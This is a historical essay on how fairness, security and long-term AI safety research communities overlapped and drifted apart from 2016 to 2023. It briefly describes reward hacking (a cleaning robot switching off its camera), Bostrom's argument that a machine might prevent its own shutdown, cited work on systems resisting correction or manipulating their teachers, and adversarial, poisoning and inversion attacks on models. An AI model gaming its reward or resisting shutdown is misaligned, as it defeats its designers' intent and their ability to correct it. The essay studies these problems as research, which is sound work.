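# How fairness, security and long-term AI safety researchers came together and then separated, 2016 to 2023

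## Who were the three groups of researchers, and what did each study?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn rules from examples. As banks, police forces and internet companies began relying on it in the 2010s, the researchers who studied what could go wrong fell roughly into three groups. Fairness researchers studied discrimination, accountability and transparency in automated decisions. Security researchers studied how attackers can make a machine-learning system fail or leak data, and how to prevent it. Long-term safety researchers studied how to keep future, more capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Between 2016 and about 2020, the three groups shared workshops, reviewers and some funders. By 2023, fairness and long-term safety researchers were quarrelling in public over which dangers deserved attention and money, while security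 researchers mostly stayed out of it.

To see how their interests differed, suppose a bank trains a model on past borrowers' incomes, debts, years in the same job, and whether they repaid. The model scores each new applicant, and the bank lends to those above a cut-off. A fairness researcher would check whether the model wrongly rejects people from one group more often than people from another. A security researcher would try to make the model approve an application it should reject. A long-term safety researcher would ask whether the lender, or society, really wants as much as possible of what the model maximises. The example suits long-term safety researchers least well, because they had far more capable systems in mind, but their question about the objective still applies.

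### Fairness researchers

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt of IBM Research and Solon Barocas of Princeton University ran the first of a yearly series of workshops called FAT/ML. The one-day event in Montreal was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main conferences in machine learning. Their call for the workshop, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a report from that year in which the White House called for research into the danger of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". Barocas and Selbst (2014) raised a similar concern in legal scholarship, arguing in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a model can inherit the prejudices of the people whose past decisions make up its data.

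Hardt had already explained in *How big data is unfair* (2014) why clean data would not be enough. A model generally improves with more examples, and a minority by definition supplies fewer, so the model tends to judge its members less accurately. An overall error rate hides this. If 100 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to a minority, and a model misjudges half of them and nobody else, it makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. (Hardt used the same percentages for a program that sorts real names from fake ones.) The blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016) describes a lending example from the computer scientist Aaron Roth. His model predicts repayment from the number of credit cards a person holds and their score on the SAT, an American college admission test. The minority is more creditworthy but has lower test scores, so a cut-off that suits the majority turns away minority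 applicants who would have repaid.

Comparing error rates between groups became a formal definition in October 2016, when Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used lending as their running case. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an applicant whom the model approves, and A for the applicant's group. The model satisfies *equal opportunity* if

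Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

This means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups. A stricter condition, *equalized odds*, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Hardt and his co-authors rejected the simpler requirement that both groups receive loans at the same rate. A bank could meet that requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Where repayment rates differ between the groups, it would also rule out a model that predicted repayment perfectly.

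Equal opportunity is harder to check than the equation suggests, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records cannot show how many good borrowers it turned away. Barocas made the related point in his lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) that when a firm limits its contact with a group, members of the group may lose the chance to show that they are exceptions to the trend.

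The Montreal workshop drew lawyers and policy people as well as computer scientists. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014) that the panel argued over whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models. The workshop's call had included the underlying question of whether a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) stays accurate once the public can see what it relies on. A credit-scoring model might not, because applicants who know what raises a score will try to raise it.

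### Security researchers

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. A spammer could misspell words that the filter counted as suspicious, or add words typical of legitimate email. From 2005, spammers put their text inside images, and when filters became able to extract the text, spammers added random noise to the images. Similarly, a virus writer can pad a program with instructions that never run. This changes the code that a detector examines without making the program less harmful.

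Through this work, security researchers developed the habit of writing down a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the loan model, the attacker may be an applicant who wants approval, knows only what the form asks for, and can open another credit card but cannot change a repayment history held elsewhere. Security researchers call this attack evasion because it changes only the input to a trained model. If a dishonest broker adds invented borrowers to the bank's training records, the attack is called poisoning and requires a different defence.

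The result that made the subject famous came from researchers in deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, usually one too slight for a person to notice. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. They named these altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when they were so noisy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarial digits right. Many adversarial examples also worked against a second network that the researchers had trained on different data, so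 an attacker might not need access to the target network.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total. The explanation implied that simple models would share the flaw, and a basic digit classifier did get 99.9% of altered images wrong, although people could still read them. A loan form has perhaps twenty inputs, so tiny changes to them add up to much less. An applicant who wants to fool the bank is more like the spammer, who makes a few larger changes and has to keep them plausible.

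Biggio and Roli objected to histories that start the field in 2014, saying the newer work had rediscovered well-known phenomena. Their objection points to a division within the security group. Some members came from computer security and had a workshop at NIPS in 2007 and a regular one called AISec. Others came from deep learning and began studying attacks because the networks they were building had turned out to be easy to fool.

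### Long-term safety researchers

Long-term safety researchers studied how AI systems could do harm even when nobody attacks them, because their designers gave them the wrong goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known account of this concern. It argued that people might be unable to stop a machine much more capable than themselves from pursuing a badly chosen goal, because gathering resources and preventing its own shutdown would help the machine achieve almost any goal. Before the book, most work on the subject took place at small institutes, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

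An open letter in January 2015 brought concern about long-term AI safety into the mainstream of AI research. It followed a private conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute organised and funded with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." More than 8,000 people signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Their signatures are poor evidence that they agreed with Bostrom, because the letter never mentions superintelligence and someone who cared only about self-driving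 cars could have signed it in good conscience.

The research agenda attached to the letter was more specific. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided the technical work into four kinds:

- verification, which means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, which means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave badly all the same ("Did I build the right system?");
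- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, which means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers tell it to collect as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and collect it again. A bank that wants sound lending but tells its model to maximise interest and fees makes a similar mistake, because the customers who score best may be the ones who never get out of debt. Fairness researchers saw this problem too. In his slides, Barocas lists several meanings that a firm might give to "the ideal customer", including the person who brings in the most profit, and warns that the choice can matter far more than the accuracy of the predictions.

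The agenda's second half applies the four headings to systems that might one day surpass people at most intellectual tasks. One question is how to design a system that will not resist being repurposed or shut down. Russell and colleagues did not claim that such systems were near. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and they quoted an earlier panel of AI scientists that had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. The agenda has a heading for security in both halves but none for discrimination in automated decisions. The closest passage is about jobs, where Russell and colleagues warn that the gains and losses from automation may divide along lines of race, class and gender.

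Two ideas from moral philosophy figured in the later quarrel. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members have backed causes including malaria nets, farm animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Longtermism, a name that came into use around 2017, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today and that their lives count equally, so reducing the chance of extinction even slightly would do a great deal of good. Researchers can study how to control advanced AI without accepting either idea, but some effective altruists were involved early. Toby Ord, who founded the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, signed the 2015 letter.

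### Workshops, committees and grants

Much of the evidence about how these groups came together and separated is administrative. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, where a programme committee of researchers reviews and selects papers. At NIPS (2014), the committee accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions, about a quarter. Papers on a subject that few reviewers know or respect will struggle to get in, so it matters who sits on the committee.

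A workshop is easier to start. A few organisers propose a theme to a conference, and if it is accepted, they get a room for a day and choose their own speakers. FAT/ML was one of 37 workshops at Montreal, and its organisers promised speakers from information security, policy and law as well as machine learning. If a subject keeps drawing people, its researchers may later found their own conference, as fairness researchers did in 2018.

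Sponsors pay for part of this. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and several investment firms supported NIPS in 2014, partly for student travel and prizes. Grants have more influence on what people study, because a funder names a subject and researchers propose projects that fit it. Four days after the open letter appeared, Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out its programme. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported at the time that the Future of Life Institute would administer the money.

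Programmes, committee lists and grant announcements record names and dates, so they are good evidence of who met and who paid. They are weaker evidence of what researchers thought of one another, since two people can serve on the same committee for years without reading each other's work.

### The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

From about 2020, most people counted fairness researchers under "AI ethics" and called long-term safety research "AI safety". The term "AI safety" was in use by 2015, when CSER, a Cambridge research centre, described Bostrom as one of several "AI safety researchers" in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term in its title but treated it as a phrase from public discussion. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety to the writings of Bostrom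 and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). It says AI ethics grew from older studies of how algorithms affect society.

AI ethics had its own peer-reviewed conferences, but AI safety did not. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore sampled the two fields differently. For AI ethics, it used the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. For AI safety, it used an earlier collection of papers and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

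Security has no settled place under either "ethics" or "safety". The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, includes building secure systems. On the ethics side, the organisers of the first FAccT conference named one of its tracks "Theory and Security". AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017, has neither "ethics" nor "safety" in its name.

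## What technical problems did the three groups have in common?

In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast part of the long-term safety agenda as ordinary machine-learning research. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended harm from badly designed systems, and not about superintelligence. They thought the subject did not need such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative. Using an office cleaning robot as their example, they described five problems:

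- side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster;
- reward hacking, as when a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own camera;
- scalable oversight, because people cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray object belongs to somebody;
- safe exploration, because a robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
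- distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as when the robot moves from an office to a factory floor.

Towards the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed six related subjects: privacy, fairness, security, abuse (people using machine learning to attack others), transparency and policy. It predicted "fruitful intersection" between these and its own five problems, but treated fairness and security as related subjects rather than part of its own. It also set itself somewhat apart from the institutes where concern about long-term safety had begun, which it filed under "Futurist Community" and described as having done little with modern machine learning.

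Work on distributional shift and work on fairness overlapped in speech recognition. As an experiment on distributional shift, Amodei and his co-authors proposed building a speech recogniser that would detect when its output for noisy or accented speech was uncertain. Two years later, a fairness paper opened with a recogniser that works well overall but badly for people with minority accents. It cited as evidence an earlier speech recognition paper with Amodei as first author. Fairness researchers could study the worse service that people with these accents received, which long-term safety researchers could treat as a failure on unfamiliar data.

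### The worst-case formula

Take the bank again, and suppose that 90% of its applicants belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. It can choose between two models with these error rates:

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 25% |
| Model B | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 10% |

A bank that wants the lowest average error would choose A, which makes 70 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, compared with 82 for B. If the bank instead wants the lowest error rate in its worst-served group, it would choose B, which makes 10 mistakes among the 100 minority applicants, compared with 25 for A. However, B makes 27 more mistakes than A among majority applicants.

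The bank might prefer B even if it didn't care about fairness. If it opens in a city where the minority makes up 30% of applicants, A's average error rises to 11.0% and B's to only 8.6%. B has the lower average error wherever the minority makes up more than one in six applicants. A bank that doesn't know who its future applicants will be therefore has a reason to look at the error rate for the group with the most errors.

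Distributionally robust optimisation generalises this choice. Let θ stand for the numbers that training adjusts, and let the loss measure how wrong a prediction is. A distribution Q describes how common each kind of case is, and E_Q[loss] is the average loss on cases drawn from Q. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Worst-case training prepares for a whole set U of distributions:

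min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss]

It minimizes the model's loss under the most damaging distribution in U. The kind of protection depends entirely on which distributions U contains.

Worst-group fairness is the case where U contains every possible mixture of the bank's demographic groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. The maximum loss over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the maximum over a few groups.

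To get adversarial robustness, let U contain every distribution that an attacker could produce by changing each input slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of loss(x + δ)]

where x is an input, δ is a change to it, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. This has the maximum inside the average, but it comes to the same thing. The attacker can choose the worst change for each input separately, so the worst average is the average of the worst results. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the formal version, for a distance between distributions that limits how far any single example may move.

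Mądry and his co-authors trained networks on inputs altered in this way, a method called adversarial training. Their best network classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

For distributional shift, U can contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) cited attacks, changes in the mix of inputs and moves to a new domain as reasons for this protection, but they could guarantee it only for small to moderate changes.

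Mądry and colleagues traced the formula to the mid-twentieth-century work of the statistician Abraham Wald. Researchers who used it did not all use the same methods. A trainer can protect a group by giving more weight to records already in the data, but has to create new, altered records to protect against an attacker. Sinha and colleagues chose a measure of distance that allows for new records, because some common alternatives only reweight existing ones.

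### Fairness papers that used it

Hongseok Namkoong, who had worked on attacks with Sinha and Duchi, joined a fairness project the next year. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, the paper that opened with the speech recogniser, Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) asked how to protect a minority when a company does not know who belongs to it. They also worried that the problem would get worse over time, because people who get poor service leave, their data leaves with them, and the next model serves the remaining members of the group even worse.

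They chose a set U wide enough to cover any group above a minimum size. If a group makes up 10% of users, counting each member ten times and everyone else zero times produces a population made up only of that group. If U includes every reweighting that counts people up to ten times, it therefore covers every group of at least 10%, whoever is in it. In practice, the algorithm ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and concentrates on the rest.

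In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training usually began to fail the shrinking minority after about 300 rounds of retraining, while worst-case training kept its accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and his co-authors then built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers who each copied out ten tweets. With African-American English as the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, and the majority lost only a little. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers assigned each worker a dialect whether or not the worker spoke it, and only simulated changes in the user base over time.

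In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied the easier case in which the trainer knows each example's group. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could do well by guessing dark hair for every man. Ordinary training produced 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

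At first, worst-case training scored the same 41.1% in the worst group. The network was large enough to fit its training data perfectly, so its loss was close to zero in every group, which left no worst group to improve. Its failures appeared only on new images. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from memorising, worst-case training reached 86.7% in the worst group and 93.5% on average. The penalty did not help ordinary training, which scored 37.8% in the worst group with it.

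The researchers used the same algorithm on photographs of birds, where the groups were not groups of people. Most waterbirds in the training set appeared against water, and only 56 of 4,795 images showed one on land. The algorithm raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.0% to 84.6%. A fairness researcher could care about the first experiment and a long-term safety researcher about the second, but both experiments used the same code. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for long-term safety research, helped fund this project and the 2018 one.

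### Reward gaming as a search for adversarial examples

Security and long-term safety researchers also shared an idea. Designers often cannot write down what they want from a system, so they train a second model, called a learned reward function, to score its behaviour. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that this function could have the same weakness as an image classifier. If the reward function mistakenly gives some strange behaviour a high score, a system trained to maximise the score may find that behaviour.

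A system in training searches for behaviour that its reward function scores highly, much as an attacker searches for an input that a classifier gets wrong, and some of that behaviour may be bad by the designers' own standards. Suppose a reward model rates an office's cleanliness from camera images. A robot that discovers an arrangement of rubbish that the model rates as spotless has found an adversarial example, as Szegedy and his co-authors did when they found images that a network labelled as ostriches. The robot's search is a by-product of training rather than an attack, and it does not have to stay within small changes to a normal image.

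Following this comparison, Amodei and his co-authors proposed borrowing a defence, adversarial training, for reward functions, but warned that it would address only some reward hacking. For example, when a robot switches off its camera, the model that judges the images makes no error, because a black image does show no mess. Panellists discussed the same analogy at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one caution from the panel was that near-term and long-term problems may look alike even though solutions to one do not transfer to the other.

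### Conflicts between fairness, robustness and privacy

Several results from 2018 onwards suggested that progress on one problem did not help with the others, though it might have been expected to if one formula covered them all.

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues identified a conflict between their method, worst-case training, and a standard defence against poisoned data. The defence discards records that fit the model badly, but worst-case training gives them more weight. The algorithm may therefore treat a dishonest broker's invented borrowers as a neglected minority. The researchers left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such an attacker.

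A different problem with adversarial training is that it can harm accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The dataset has as many cats as cars, so cats were not underrepresented. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images of cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on cars only from 1.8% to 6.1%. Cats also gained less protection from attacks. The adversarially trained network still misclassified 82.7% of cats under attack, compared with 34.3% of cars.

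To explain this, Xu and his co-authors analysed a simple case with two classes, one more spread out than the other and therefore harder to classify. They proved that hardening the best linear classifier moves its boundary towards the harder class, which increases errors on that class and reduces them on the easier one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps across many datasets and network designs. It also reports that giving the weaker classes more weight lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

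One reason not to expect fairness from adversarial training is that Mądry's formula takes the worst case over changes to each input but still averages over the inputs. A model can lower that average by improving on cars at the expense of cats. Protection for groups has to be added to U separately. However, cats and cars are a poor stand-in for people, and a recent experiment on demographic groups had a different result.

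In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. A small neural network predicted a high income 18.6 percentage points more often for men than for women. Adversarial training left this gap almost unchanged, at 18.3 points. With the training, an attacker could widen the gap by only 0.6 points, compared with 5.6 points without it. Earlier work they cite found that adversarial training increased another measure of unfairness on data from the same source, so the effect depends on the measure and the set-up.

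Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the gap during training. Under attack, this cut the gap from 18.9 to 9.6 points and lowered balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high and low earners, by 3.1 points. The limit also reversed the result on equal opportunity, the definition that Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed ten years earlier. The model had recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 9.9 points, but with the limit it recognised the women more often, by 9.8 points. These are averages of only three runs, but Rivas and Frank also proved that equal opportunity can fail by any amount in either direction, even if two groups receive favourable predictions at exactly the same rate.

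The conflict with privacy has a clearer mechanism. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Replacing a record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method caps each example's influence on each training step, which researchers call clipping, and then adds random noise.

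Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the effect of differential privacy on handwritten digit recognition after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Adding privacy lowered the network's accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77%, while its accuracy on 2s, which had been 99%, fell by one point. A batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Because the network had more to learn from them, they initially produced much larger adjustments than other digits did. Clipping removed most of each large adjustment, and the noise obscured much of what remained. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so the damage came mainly from combining clipping with noise. They found the same pattern with darker-skinned faces and with tweets in African-American English.

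Later studies complicated the picture:

- *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that on two census-type datasets the minority did not always lose more accuracy.
- *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that groups with lower accuracy also tended to get weaker privacy. In one collection of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.
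- The review *SoK* (2023) describes a different private training method that produced smaller gaps at similar levels of privacy.

Combining privacy with worst-group training remained hard because worst-group training is meant to give members of a struggling group more influence on the model, and clipping reduces that influence. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) addresses this conflict with an algorithm that draws examples from the struggling group more often, instead of giving each one more weight, and adjusts the clipping so that the privacy guarantee holds for every group. The algorithm achieved substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy. The guarantee covers a person's features and label but not their group membership, which may be what a member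 of a minority most wants to hide.

Security researchers also found that their own goals conflicted. Some attacks reconstruct training images, such as faces, from a finished model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that among three general-purpose defences, those that leaked less were easier to fool with adversarial examples. Three months later, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extended the finding to a much wider range of defences. Technical conflicts therefore arose within groups as well as between them, and they cannot alone explain why fairness and long-term safety researchers later fell out.

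### What the formula leaves out

Worst-case training assumes that the loss measures the right thing, so it connects fairness and security more closely than it connects either of them to long-term safety. Of the five problems from 2016, distributional shift fits the formula directly, and some work on safe exploration also optimised for the worst case. Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designers chose the wrong objective, and better worst-case training makes a system pursue that objective more reliably. Scalable oversight is hard because checking the right objective takes too many resources.

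Someone also has to choose the groups. Sagawa and colleagues needed a group label for every training example. Rivas and Frank used the two sexes recorded in the census data, and pointed out that this ignores nonbinary people and anyone whose disadvantage comes from a combination of traits. Recent work on language models defines groups more broadly. In *RobustDebias* (2026), which uses worst-case training to reduce bias, a sentence belongs to the gender group if it contains gendered language, so the groups consist of sentences rather than people. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) uses the worst-group idea to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. Some of its groups are questions that suggest the user knows little about health or finance, and others are different ways of phrasing the same question. The paper counts only some of these groups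 as matters of fairness, although the mathematics is the same for all of them.

A method that leaves the groups unspecified still involves a choice about whom to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues warned that the people their method protects may not be the people who have suffered discrimination, and called it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. Those uses include the bank example and most of the cases that had brought lawyers to the fairness workshops.

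Finally, the formula only compares models with one another. The bank can use it to choose B over A, but not to decide whether to use any model, and B still misjudges one minority applicant in ten. Fairness researchers increasingly asked whether a bank should score people at all, as part of a wider criticism of mathematical definitions of fairness.

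## Which meetings and committees did they share?

In May 2016, the White House announced four public workshops on artificial intelligence, which would feed into a single government report. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy worked with different hosts in different cities:

- Seattle, 24 May: law and policy, with the University of Washington's law school and its Tech Policy Lab;
- Washington, 7 June: AI for social good;
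- Pittsburgh, 28 June: safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon University;
- New York, 7 July: social and economic effects in the near term, with New York University's Information Law Institute.

Safety and discrimination therefore had separate days and separate hosts before most of the shared workshops began. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in Pittsburgh, treated safety as an engineering problem and gave the example of a self-driving car that has to get through road works on a rainy night. According to Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, the 17 experts came from organizations such as Google, Uber and the military research agency DARPA. Neither announcement mentions discrimination.

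The New York organisers limited themselves to the next five to ten years, which left little room for the long-term safety agenda. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted their themes, which were social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. GeekWire reported that Latanya Sweeney of Harvard described her study of a Google advertising program that offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black. Google had declined her request to change it.

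### The Partnership on AI

By 2018, Ed Felten, the White House official who announced the workshops, was back at Princeton and co-chairing a group on fairness at the Partnership on AI. In *The Partnership on AI*, Heer (2018) described the Partnership as a consortium of more than 70 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, with a board that included people from Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union and OpenAI. When the research institute Data & Society joined in May 2017, it complained of the "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" that surrounded AI and proposed "grounded research" as a remedy (Data & Society, 2017).

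The Partnership on AI held its first general meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and then set up three working groups, on labour, fairness and safety. The fairness group, with 70 representatives, first met in London in early May 2018. The safety group first met in San Francisco on 24 May, according to the Partnership's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018). Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft co-chaired the safety group.

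The Partnership on AI placed security under its safety working group, whose charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, included attacks on machine-learning systems already in use. The charter covered both urgent problems in medicine and transport and "longer-term" ones. It also included a question that would have suited the fairness group just as well: "Who defines what it means for a technology to be safe?" People from all three fields could belong to the Partnership, but a member who joined only one working group could spend the year without meeting members of the others.

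### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Machine-learning researchers meanwhile organised three workshops of their own, all called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) in June 2016, at NIPS that December and at ICML again in August 2017. The workshops brought security and long-term safety together but barely covered fairness.

Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge helped organise all three. Their co-organisers for the first were Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steinhardt's Stanford colleague Percy Liang, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Dietterich was due to speak at the White House workshop in Pittsburgh five days later. Critch and Taylor's institute was one of the small ones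 that had studied long-term safety before it was respectable, so their organising a workshop with the AAAI's president was a sign that the subject had gained acceptance.

Steinhardt's call for papers, *CfP* (2016), invited work on robustness, including to inputs that an attacker had chosen; adaptation, including to data that had nothing in common with the training data; and monitoring. The organisers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoed the open letter of 2015.

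In the call for the December workshop, Steinhardt (2016) said he hoped to attract researchers in human-robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems. The following year, in *CfP*, Weller (2017) named reinforcement learning (training by reward), human-robot interaction, game theory, cognitive science and security. Both lists included security but not fairness.

Some questions in these calls were close to ones that fairness researchers were asking. All three calls included the question of what to do when a system's behaviour affects its training data, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. The two later calls also included the question of how to make sure that a system "reflects the values of the humans who use it". A fairness researcher might have objected to "who use it", because a credit-scoring model can harm loan applicants, but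 the people who use it work for the bank.

The Cambridge research centre CSER, one of the sponsors of the December workshop, explained why it supported such events. They "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue", CSER wrote, and it counted 29 papers on AI safety at this one. That is a wide use of the term. In a list of papers relevant to long-term safety, Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked three from the workshop:

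- Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied a system that learns its goal from people while pursuing it, and so has a reason to manipulate what they teach it.
- Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell asked whether a robot should always obey an order to switch off.
- Zachary Lipton and colleagues tried to stop a system from forgetting past disasters and repeating them.

Krakovna's list was a selection, so there may have been more. But CSER's stated aim was to establish long-term safety within machine learning. Security researchers were useful allies because they already studied failures that machine-learning researchers took seriously. As far as the calls for papers show, CSER did not plan an alliance with fairness researchers.

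### AIES and SafeAI

Fairness and long-term safety researchers shared a programme at AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society that the AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery founded in 2018. The first conference sold out, with more than 300 people registered. Its programme chairs were the economist Jason Furman, the lawyer Gary Marchant, the philosopher Huw Price and the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. Price was also academic director of CSER. Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a long-term safety researcher at DeepMind, sat on the programme committee. The sponsors included IBM and organisations concerned with human extinction.

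On 2 February 2018, the conference held an hour-long session on "value alignment" and then one on "bias and fairness", both in the same room and chaired by Furman, according to AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The first session included Ryan Carey's paper on how a system that learns its goals from people might still resist correction. In the second, researchers presented ways to find and reduce bias in text classifiers and other models. Each session had four ten-minute talks and ended with a twenty-minute panel of its speakers. The format put both groups in one audience, but each panel had researchers from only one group.

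In the same year, fairness researchers held the first meeting of their own conference, FAT* (later FAccT). Nobody on its published list of organisers and committee members was also on the AIES list. By 2019, Solon Barocas, who had co-founded the first fairness workshops, and Nicholas Mattei of IBM sat on both programme committees. Seven of the auxiliary reviewers at AIES were also on the FAT* committee, including Barocas's co-author Andrew Selbst.

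The 2019 programme mixed its subjects more thoroughly. AIES's *The Second AAAI/ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019) lists Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, as chair of the session on algorithmic fairness and as a presenter of "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment". That paper, written with Hadfield-Menell, compared an AI system's objective to a contract, which can never cover every case. The next session, "Measurement and Justice", included the prize-winning student paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, on what happened after an audit publicly named companies whose AI products had performed worse for some groups than for others.

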